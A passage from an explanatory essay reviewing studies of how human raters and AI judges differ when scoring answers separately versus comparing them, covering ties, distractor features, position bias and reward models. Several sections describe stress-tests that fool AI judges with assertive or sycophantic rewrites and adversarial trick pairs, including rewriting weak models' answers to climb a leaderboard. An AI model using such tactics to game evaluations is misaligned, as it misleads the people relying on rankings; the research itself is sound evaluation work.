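Bansal and colleagues count the last two rows as inconsistent, so they conclude that the two formats disagree for about 60% of pairs. But only 14% of pairs reversed in the strict sense. Most of the disagreement involved ties, which are common when people rate answers of similar quality on a seven-point scale. Ties were less common in direct comparisons (31% of pairs, against 41% for ratings). Comparison may have helped people tell the answers apart, but the form also had instructions to use the "equal" option sparingly.

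Some disagreement would have occurred even without a change of format, because raters often disagree with one another. To measure this, the researchers checked how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others. They gave full credit when the verdicts were the same and half credit when only one was a tie. The match was 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives a match of 63.1% between ratings and comparisons (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). By this measure, ratings and comparisons differed no more than different people's comparisons did.

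This test isn't quite fair, because the fourth person's verdict was a single judgment, while each format's verdict combined three people's judgments and should have been less noisy. Format may therefore still have an effect, but probably a much smaller one than the 60% figure suggests.

The reversals also tended to involve answers that were closer in rated quality. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when ratings and comparisons favored the same answer, and 1.28 when they favored different ones. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this, because a small change in an attribute's weight can reverse only a narrow lead. But random error would also reverse narrow leads more often than wide ones.

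It is less clear which attributes gained weight. According to the paper's abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. One of the paper's examples suggests the opposite. The task was to write a question of 15 to 30 words with a blank to fill in, using two characters' names once each. Neither answer had a blank, and one was also far too long and kept repeating the names. People who saw only the long answer gave it 1 or 2 out of 7 for breaking the rules, while the other answer received 4 or 5. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the long one, and one of them said the other was "kind of boring in comparison".

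The people in that example who saw one answer seem to have judged it against the instructions, while those who saw two seem to have judged them partly against each other. If so, the separate judgments were better, because the instructions were the right standard. Comparison may have distracted people from a relevant reference here, whereas in the ice cream experiment it distracted them from an irrelevant one. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

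Comparison did not appear to make people favour longer answers. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length. However, the researchers had capped answers at 128 tokens (word fragments), so few could have looked impressively long. Today's systems often write several hundred words, which leaves more room for a bias towards length.

### The same scale in both modes

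These results can't show the effect of evaluation mode alone, because the answer scale changed too. A change of scale can reverse a preference by itself, as it did in Nowlis and Simonson's microwave study.

Bansal and colleagues also ran a smaller test that avoids this problem. Raters saw two answers together and gave each one a score from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those from the original separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Since both sets of ratings used the same scale, this test comes much closer to isolating the effect of seeing answers together rather than separately.

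The 58% is hard to interpret, though. It includes ties, so a rater who scores two answers 5 and 5 separately but 5 and 6 side by side counts as inconsistent. The paper doesn't say how many preferences reversed, which attributes gained weight, or whether the raters in this test were people or an AI model. It also doesn't report how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from comparison.

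A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to rate either one answer alone or two side by side, and would include answers with known omissions and mistakes. It could show whether joint evaluation changes the ratings and whether it increases the better answer's lead.

### Does the format affect trained models?

Bansal and colleagues also examined whether the feedback format affects reward models. They trained one on separate ratings and another on pairwise comparisons. Both kinds of feedback came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, because human feedback was too expensive to collect at that scale.

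For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some people compared the two answers directly, and others rated answers one at a time. The table shows how far each reward model raised Alpaca-7B's win rate above that of a randomly selected answer:

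| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained in the same format, but the evidence is uneven. People who compared answers clearly favoured the reward model trained on comparisons, but the 0.7-point difference in separate ratings is too small to mean much.

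Two explanations fit this pattern. Training on comparisons may have produced real improvements that people could recognise only by comparing answers. Or GPT-3.5-Turbo and the human raters may both have given too much weight to some feature that stands out in a comparison, and the reward model learned to select for it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no independent measure of which answers were better.

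### Confidence and factual errors

Accuracy is a better test of the formats than preference because researchers can check it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did so in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Both groups evaluated the answers jointly, in pairs, but didn't have to choose between them. The researchers used this format because an earlier study had found that raters agreed most when they scored each of several outputs shown together, although agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

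To vary how confident the answers sounded, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. They then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

| Style of answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
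|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the exact reverse of the researchers' ranking. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more in them.

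The researchers checked about 300 answers across five styles, so each percentage is based on roughly 60 answers or fewer. They knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers that small mistakes in the researchers' checking are unlikely to explain the result.

Confidence still misled people who could see a second answer. But nobody saw an answer alone, so the experiment can't show whether comparison reduced the problem or made it worse. An assertive tone is easy to recognise in a single answer, so it might mislead people just as much in separate evaluation. In both formats, raters often can't spot a factual error without looking it up. The crowdworkers' instructions were to use Google or Wikipedia, but that takes time, and they may think an answer that sounds certain doesn't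 need checking.

Raters also let one fault affect their judgment of others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a proper answer with one that the same model had written for a different question. Raters correctly gave the misplaced answer a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on the question. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression and then judge each kind of error in light of it. An obviously bad answer may also make the one beside it look more trustworthy, but testing that would require ratings of the same answers alone.

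Factual errors affected overall scores much less than refusals did, perhaps because anyone can see a refusal. One possible remedy is to make raters look for errors before they give a verdict. Crowdworkers who used an error checklist gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors they marked than were the scores of people who hadn't seen the checklist. A checklist therefore changes what people consider, even though both answers are already in front of them, but it can't help much with errors they fail to find.

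### Nearly identical answers

Comparison can also lead people to base a verdict on a trivial difference. Two good models may write much the same summary of a news article, and each may word its summary differently every time. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, asked how much people's preference between two models depends on which outputs they happen to see.

Raters compared five pairs of summaries for each article or dialogue. Each pair had one summary from each model, and raters could say they had no preference. Across 100 news articles, raters picked the same model for all five pairs only 46% of the time.

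This result is compatible with fairly strong preferences. Someone who preferred one model's summary in 86% of pairs would pick that model five times in a row about 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47), while someone who chose at random would pick the same model five times in a row only about 6% of the time. But the result also shows that one comparison per article is an unreliable basis for ranking two models.

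To predict when preferences will be inconsistent, Ghosh and colleagues define a measure called separability. Let S_AA be the average similarity between different summaries that model A writes of the same text, S_BB the same for model B, and S_AB the average similarity between a summary by A and one by B. Separability is

max(S_AA, S_BB) − S_AB

Suppose model A's summaries have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other and model B's have 0.7. If the similarity between the two models' summaries is 0.75, separability is only 0.05, and a rater would struggle to tell the models apart. If the similarity between the models is instead 0.3, separability is 0.5, and the models have recognisably different styles or content.

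In the experiment, three people rated summaries of each of 200 texts. When separability was 0.2 or less, most raters picked each model at least once. At around 0.4, fewer than half did, and raters were even more consistent at higher separability.

An inconsistent preference isn't necessarily a mistake. If Model A wrote the better summary in one pair and the worse one in the next, a careful rater should switch. Switching is a concern if it comes from differences she would never notice when reading one summary, as with the loudspeakers in the soundproof room. The experiment can't show which happened, because everyone judged pairs and none of the summaries had a known correct ranking.

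Collecting preferences mainly on texts with high separability would make the verdicts more consistent, but it could leave out important cases. Two summaries can be almost identical except that one gets a casualty figure wrong. They would score as very similar on the usual measures of textual similarity, but a reader should strongly prefer the accurate one. Ghosh and colleagues also warn against discarding such texts, and suggest sampling from different levels of separability instead.

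### Labels can change the verdict

What people are told about who wrote each text may also influence their judgments. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one short story in 99 ways. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. 556 people saw pairs of passages side by side and chose the one that better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

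Some participants saw no information about authorship. Others saw correct labels, and a third group saw the labels reversed, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. The share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage was:

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels on the same two passages changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points. The task was to choose the passage that fitted the style, so the label was a distractor feature, meaning something appealing that has no bearing on the criterion. People still used the label even though they could see both passages.

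In the hiring experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, comparison seemed to reduce the influence of a candidate's sex. The results may differ partly because employers could compare two test scores, while people judging literary style have nothing so definite to rely on. Seeing two contrasting labels could also make authorship more noticeable than seeing one label on a single passage. But nobody in Haverals and Martin's experiment judged a passage alone, so we can't tell from it whether comparison strengthened or weakened the effect of the labels.

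The 13.7-point result for people may also reflect more than a preference for human writing. One label named a celebrated author and his translator, and the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so the author's prestige could account for some of the difference. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those labels only on AI models.

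One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, has a rule that anyone can check, because the text must avoid a particular letter, in this case "e". The human-written passage never used it, while GPT-4's used it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people still chose GPT-4's passage. When the labels were reversed, so that GPT-4's passage was credited to a human, 6 of 33 did, though with so few people that difference could be chance. The AI models showed the opposite pattern, choosing GPT-4's passage in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with reversed labels.

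Overall, 18 of the 64 people who saw labels chose the passage that broke the rule. With both texts in front of them, they could have found the mistake by looking for one letter. Comparison may have made the passages' tone and readability easier to judge, but it didn't make them check. An outside standard shows that many side-by-side verdicts were wrong, both here and in the study by Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers missed factual errors. It doesn't show whether separate verdicts would have been better.

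The AI models also explained their choices, both in this experiment and in a larger one with passages by 14 models. In the larger experiment, the researchers compared each model's explanations for the same two passages before and after swapping the labels. When a model discussed rule-following both times, its argument switched to favouring the other passage in about 30% of cases. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may be rationalisations rather than the actual reasons for the choices.

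### Preferring an answer without thinking a person wrote it

People don't always prefer the text that seems more human. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For 400 pairs, 100 annotators said which answer seemed more likely to be written by a person and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

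The AI answers were of three kinds. A model wrote some of them directly, and wrote others after seeing a real answer as an example. For the third kind, the researchers used a method called OMRA, which finds passages that explain too much and rewrites them. The results were:

| AI answers | Pairs | AI answer seemed more human | AI answer preferred | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
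| Written after an example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| Revised with OMRA | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The "reversal rate" here measures how often people's judgment of which answer was more human conflicted with their preference, not how often preferences reversed between joint and separate evaluation. The annotators made both judgments with the same two answers in view, so only the criterion changed, not the evaluation mode or the type of response. A person can think, without contradiction, that one answer sounds more human and the other is more useful.

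The annotators usually recognised the directly written AI answers and still preferred most of them. So suspecting that an AI wrote something doesn't have to count heavily against it, at least when people want an answer to a question rather than literature. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that asking about authorship and preference together may have influenced the replies. Someone who has just identified the human answer may think harder about whether human authorship is a good reason to prefer it.

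The preference for AI answers is more surprising because the models' idea of an engaging answer differed from what earned votes on the sites. When the researchers asked models to write more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers to the same question, the popular ones stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes.

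The difference between the annotators' preferences and the site's votes is hard to attribute to evaluation mode. A thorough answer may look better when someone has to compare it with a thinner one, but site users often see several answers to a question too. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and how many people saw it, and a site user can scroll past a long explanation without voting, whereas the annotators had to read both answers and pick one. Neither measure can establish which answers were more accurate, because both record what people liked.

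## Are AI judges more biased when they compare than when they score?

Irrelevant features seem to sway AI judges more when they compare two answers than when they score each one alone, at least if the judge is fairly weak or someone has made the worse answer look attractive. On ordinary pairs, comparison is often more accurate than scoring. Scores also look more robust than they are, because when a judge gives two answers the same score, any small preference between them doesn't show.

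Studies of human raters seldom had a right answer to check the raters' judgments against. With AI judges, researchers can easily edit hundreds of answers so that they know which of two is better, then have the judge both compare the answers in each pair and score them separately.

### Adding a feature that shouldn't matter

In 2025, researchers studied what they call distracted evaluation, in which a distractor feature, such as a confident tone, draws a judge away from the criterion it is supposed to apply. Their criterion was whether an answer followed its instructions. They built 400 tasks from IF-Eval, a test with requirements that a simple program can check, such as a word limit or a bulleted list.

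A language model then rewrote answers to add one of three distractor features. Assertive rewrites sounded authoritative and left no room for doubt. Prolix ones used dense, academic language, and sycophantic ones were extremely polite and accommodating. The model's instructions were to change only the tone and to leave facts, numbers and even mistakes alone. Four open models acted as judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers excluded GPT models, partly because these had written or edited the answers.

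The experiment had two main tests. In the fixed-quality test, both answers met the criterion equally well, so a distractor feature should have made no difference. In the variable-quality test, one answer followed the instructions and the other broke them, at three levels of severity. The researchers made the worse answer more assertive and checked whether judges still ranked it lower.

Distractor features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, but only 9% of the preferences implied by pointwise scores. At face value, the judges were about four times as easy to distract when they compared as when they scored.

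### How ties can hide a bias

When two answers were equally good, their pointwise scores tied in 85–93% of cases, while pairwise verdicts tied in only 2–7%. A tie is correct here, so the difference is partly a real advantage of scoring. But a judge that gives equal scores this often may also miss real differences in quality, and its scores may not reveal any bias it has.

Suppose a judge's opinion of an answer can take any value, but it reports only whole-number scores. If an assertive tone raises its opinion by 0.2 points, and that opinion is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, the reported score changes only 20% of the time. In a comparison of two equally good answers, the same bias could decide every verdict. Scoring would also miss a real improvement worth 0.2 points 80% of the time.

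The 9% figure also depends on what counts as a flip. Suppose two answers both score 7, and an assertive rewrite raises one of them to 8. If a flip means that the winner has changed sides, this isn't one, because there was no winner before. Since 85–93% of pairs started tied, only 7–15% could flip under that definition, and a rate of 9% would be high. If any change from a tie counts, 9% means the scores did stay still. The average change in score would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on which answer wins.

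The 35% figure has a different weakness because all three rewriting prompts add a distractor feature and none produces a neutral paraphrase for comparison. A judge that has to pick between equally good answers bases its choice on something minor, and almost any rewording could change that choice. If neutral paraphrases flipped 20% of the verdicts, the distractor features would explain less than half of the 35%.

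A language model can favour one answer even when it gives both the same score. Before it prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the probability-weighted average of all the scores. With GPT-4o as the judge and a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied for 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the better answer still had the higher average 72% of the time. Even with a 99-point scale, 20% of pairs tied, perhaps because the model used only a few of the available numbers.

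Newer models have the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs tied. Ties matter in best-of-N selection, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time. When the researchers had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always preferred one answer, and its choices recovered some of the information the scores had lost.

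### Can scores detect a real difference?

The variable-quality test partly answers the objection about ties. Accuracy in this test was the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the answer that followed the instructions above the one that didn't. Ties didn't count as correct, so a judge couldn't do well by giving both answers the same score.

Without distractor features, judges identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the worse answer's violation of the instruction was severe. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply at the two milder levels of severity, but pointwise accuracy hardly changed. This is better evidence for scoring than the flip rates are, because it shows that the scores still reflected a broken instruction when the answer sounded confident.

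However, the test favors pointwise scoring. A judge can check an answer's length or bullet points against the instructions without seeing another answer. Tone has no such standard, and an answer may seem assertive only next to a plainer one. The evaluability hypothesis therefore predicts that comparison will add weight to tone but little to instruction-following, which is what happened. Comparison might have helped if the worse answer had instead left out something the instructions didn't mention, as in the bleach warning example.

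### Raising a weak model's rank

The same researchers also tested whether a developer could use distractor features to raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, in both formats. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate each player's strength from wins and losses. For pointwise scoring, the answer with the higher score counted as the winner.

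They then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive tone and repeated the evaluation. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the pairwise ranking by Llama 3.3 70B. The pointwise rankings changed less.

This experiment makes it unlikely that the flip rates merely reflect random reactions to new wording, because random gains and losses would mostly cancel out over many questions, and no model would rise far. But some of the rise could be deserved. Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B were weak models, and a GPT model that rewrote their answers in a confident voice may also have made them clearer, even if it left every fact unchanged.

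The researchers list GPT-4 among the low-ranked models in the pointwise ranking, although it was almost certainly one of the best two of the six. Unless this is a slip, the pointwise ranking was wrong, so its resistance to manipulation isn't much use.

### The comparative trap

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used answers that had been designed to fool a judge. They compare the problem to a job interview in which an employer who needs an engineer may choose Alice over Bob because she speaks more fluently, even though Bob has better technical skills.

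Their test, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs. One answer in each pair follows the instruction, and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The researchers also used ordinary answers from MT-Bench. In the pointwise format, the higher score won. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label:

| Judge | Trick pairs, scored | Trick pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored | Ordinary pairs, compared |
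|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge did better on the trick pairs when it scored answers separately, and better on the ordinary pairs when it compared them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared trick pairs, so it tended to choose the attractive but worse answer rather than guess at random. The gap between the two methods on trick pairs shrinks quickly as judges improve, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o, or about six of the 319 pairs.

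Jeong and colleagues give two different figures for the pairwise accuracy of another judge, Llama 3.1 8B. One is 48.6% and the other is 61.4%, the same as its pointwise accuracy. If the second figure is right, this judge was as accurate when comparing as when scoring.

Ties explain part of scoring's poor results on ordinary pairs. The researchers used whole-number scores, which allow ties, for MT-Bench because its human labels include ties. For the trick pairs, they used probability-weighted averages. They also used weighted averages on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, another test, which has no tied labels. Comparison still did better, but GPT-4o's gap was only 3.6 points (93.9% against 90.2%), compared with 17 on MT-Bench. The two sets contain different questions, so the averages may not fully explain the smaller gap.

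Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each answer before choosing, and then read 100 explanations that had led to wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer, but it seems to have given the flaw too little weight in the comparison. Asking for an explanation isn't enough to fix this, and in the main experiment it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the trick pairs from 36.1% to 31.7%.

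### Reasoning separately before comparing

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PRePair, combines the two formats:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer, and describes how good the answer is.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for the second answer, without seeing the first.
3. It then sees both answers and both descriptions, and chooses one.

One instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer listed nine uses, including self-driving cars and fraud detection, and the second described a robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two directly, it preferred the list for its breadth and criticized the vacuum cleaner answer for lacking depth. With PRePair, it assessed the list alone and pointed out that the instruction called for one example. It then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

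Comparing responses side by side should make breadth more noticeable, since a single example seems narrow only next to a long list. When the judge read the list alone, it could compare the list only with the instruction.

PRePair raised accuracy on the trick pairs for all six judges in the main experiment. The average gain of 24.48% that Jeong and colleagues report is relative. The absolute gain is about 11 percentage points, or 9 if the higher pairwise figure for Llama 3.1 8B is correct. Most of the gain came from the weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

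To test whether the separation mattered, the researchers tried a version in which the judge wrote the same two descriptions with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 37.6%, so nearly all of its improvement came from reading the answers separately. For GPT-4o, the two versions gave the same result.

PRePair needs an extra call for each answer, although the judge can reuse its description of an answer that appears in several comparisons. It also lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 on the ordinary MT-Bench pairs. On the trick pairs, simple scoring was still slightly better for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so someone who has a strong judge and expects mostly deceptive answers may gain little from PRePair.

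Another remedy worked almost as well for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy was 53.9% when it wrote its own criteria for each instruction before comparing the answers, and 58.3% when it also used PRePair. Weaker judges may therefore struggle with comparisons more because they lack a firm standard than because they see two answers at once.

### Changing one thing at a time

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AI judges scored each answer alone, scored both answers in one prompt, or named the better answer. Judges gave scores in both of the first two formats, so the difference between those results comes mainly from evaluation mode rather than the response scale.

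The effect of mode depended heavily on the kind of question. The next table compares two parts of RewardBench. Chat Hard includes many of the trick pairs from LLMBar, while Reasoning has maths and coding problems with one correct and one incorrect answer. The figures are for probability-weighted scores without a written explanation:

| Judge | Chat Hard, scored alone | Chat Hard, scored together | Reasoning, scored alone | Reasoning, scored together |
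|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 70.8% | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 45.0% | 81.9% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 54.4% | 43.0% | 77.6% | 75.1% |

Seeing both answers lowered accuracy on Chat Hard by 9 to 14 points for all four judges, even though they gave scores whether they saw one answer or both. On the reasoning problems, it raised accuracy for three of the four. This makes sense if comparison draws attention to where the answers differ. Two solutions to a maths problem usually diverge at the mistake, while the most obvious difference in a trick pair is one that someone added to mislead the judge.

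The response scale mattered too. When GPT-4o named the better answer instead of scoring both, its accuracy on Chat Hard rose back to 79.4%, almost the same as when it scored each answer separately. Across all of RewardBench, GPT-4o did best when naming a winner, with 90.5% accuracy against 88.0% for separate scores. The smaller models did best with separate scores, and Prometheus 2 did no better than chance when it named a winner without first writing an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a powerful judge can make good use of a second answer.

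These figures measure accuracy rather than bias, and the prompts for the three formats weren't identical. The results still fit Jeong and colleagues' finding that comparison does harm mainly with weak judges and deceptive answers.

### Verdicts that go round in circles

Pairwise judges can also contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores can't produce such a cycle if each answer keeps a single score, because numbers always have an order. That makes pointwise scoring more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

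Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often cycles occur. For each instruction, a judge compared three models' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle for 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and for 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so for 21–23%, whichever models it judged. That is not much better than picking each winner at random, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

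Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles when its verdicts didn't depend on the order. The researchers think it may apply different criteria to different pairs. As the choices between sound systems showed, a judge who learns from each pair can produce a cycle without making a mistake in any single comparison.

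Cycles matter when a leaderboard compares every model with the same baseline. Xu, Ruis and their co-authors ranked 20 models, using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% kept the same position throughout. Comparing every pair of models brought the rankings slightly closer to those of human voters, raising the correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%.

A third answer can also change a judge's preference between the other two, as a decoy does with human buyers. The researchers who ran the distractor experiment also showed judges three answers, then replaced one and left the other two unchanged. Llama 3 70B reversed its preference between the two unchanged answers in 7% of cases when those two came first, and in 13.5% when the replaced answer came first. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 10.5% and 17%.

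Many of these contradictions may do little damage. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most of them involve answers of nearly equal quality, where inconsistency is normal and mistakes cost little. They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their qualities, q_A and q_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

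If the difference is 0.2, A should win only 55% of the time, so even a good judge will often reverse its choice. A should win 95% of the time when the difference is 3, so a reversal there suggests the judge is unreliable. In a simulation and two sets of texts rated by people, position bias and cycles were only weakly related to how well a judge ranked the texts.

This is a good reason not to reject a judge for being inconsistent about close pairs, but a weaker reason to tolerate bias from distractor features. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a judge that favours assertive answers will keep favouring whichever model writes more assertively. The matched pairs in the distractor experiment were as close as pairs can be, but bias on such pairs can still decide which of two similar models ranks higher.

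### Accurate scores in the wrong order

A pointwise judge can also give scores close to those of human experts and still put the answers in the wrong order. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page research proposals on 20 questions. Four AI judges and a panel of people scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and ranked the proposals on the same question. The first column of figures below shows how far each judge's scores were from the panel's average. The second shows how often the judge put two proposals in the same order as the panel, leaving out ties:

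| Judge | Average error in points | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 59.8% |

Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as a typical reviewer's, but its ranking was only a little better than chance. Claude's scores were the furthest off because it marked nearly every proposal too low, yet it ranked the proposals better than Qwen or Gemini did. When most proposals deserve similar scores, a judge that gave every proposal 3.5 might look accurate without distinguishing the better ones from the worse.

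The table doesn't compare the two formats independently. The judges saw their own earlier scores when they ranked the proposals, so any mistake in the scores could have carried over to the rankings. But the scores alone show the same weakness. Qwen's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the panel's, compared with 0.58 for individual reviewers. The human figures may be slightly too high, because each reviewer's answers were also part of the panel average.

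GPT-4.1 may also be biased when it scores proposals separately. It gave proposals written with AI help an average of 0.13 points more than the others, while the human panel gave both groups the same average. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the panel wasn't quite significant (p = .059), and the two groups of proposals mostly addressed different questions.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found almost the opposite problem. Comparison initially matched human scores better than rating did, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how readily each method gave a favourable verdict. The ratings had ordered the papers equally well but placed them wrongly on the scale. Either format would therefore have worked for picking the best papers, but someone accepting every paper above a fixed score would have needed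 to adjust the cutoff.

### Newer judges

Most direct comparisons between the formats used models from 2024 or earlier, and judges have improved a lot since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o.

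Length also had almost no effect on the judges' verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although earlier work had found a strong preference for long answers. This is encouraging but a little puzzling, since longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge might favor them slightly.

Position bias varied much more. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of treating both positions equally, while Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. Some judges with a strong position bias gave almost the same verdicts every time they repeated the test, so repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues tested only pairwise comparison, so their results can't show whether these judges would have been less biased when scoring.

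A judge's confidence is also a poor warning that its verdict depends on the order of the options. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared how relevant two passages were to a search, seeing each pair in both orders. In about 75% of the cases where the two verdicts contradicted each other, the model was more than 95% confident both times.

Pointwise scoring has a position bias too, even though the judge sees only one answer. Judges often work from a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of the scores in that list for six open models. With five scores, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time when it judged news summaries, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time.

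Changing the order of the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. Many of those answers probably had nearly equal scores, so a small shift was enough to change the winner, just as a small distractor can decide a close comparison. Averaging scores over several random orders of the rubric reduces the problem. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

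## What does a model learn from side-by-side choices?

A reward model trained on side-by-side choices learns how much weight people gave each attribute when they picked one answer over another. It then uses those weights to score single answers, including ones whose readers will never see an alternative. If comparing answers led people to give an attribute too much weight, a language model trained on those scores can overemphasize that attribute in everything it writes. It is hard to say how often this happens, because preference data rarely include judgments of the same answers seen on their own.

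### From choices to scores

People see a prompt with two answers and pick one. A reward model then learns to give the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones. Finally, the developer trains the system to write answers that score highly, or has it write several and keeps the one that scores highest. One practical reason to collect choices instead of ratings is that choices vary less from one annotator to another, according to earlier research cited in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025).

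Most of these reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula from the discussion of close pairs, but replace the answers' qualities with their scores, r_A and r_B. The chance of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 points gives the higher-scoring answer a 75% chance. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for each pair is −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

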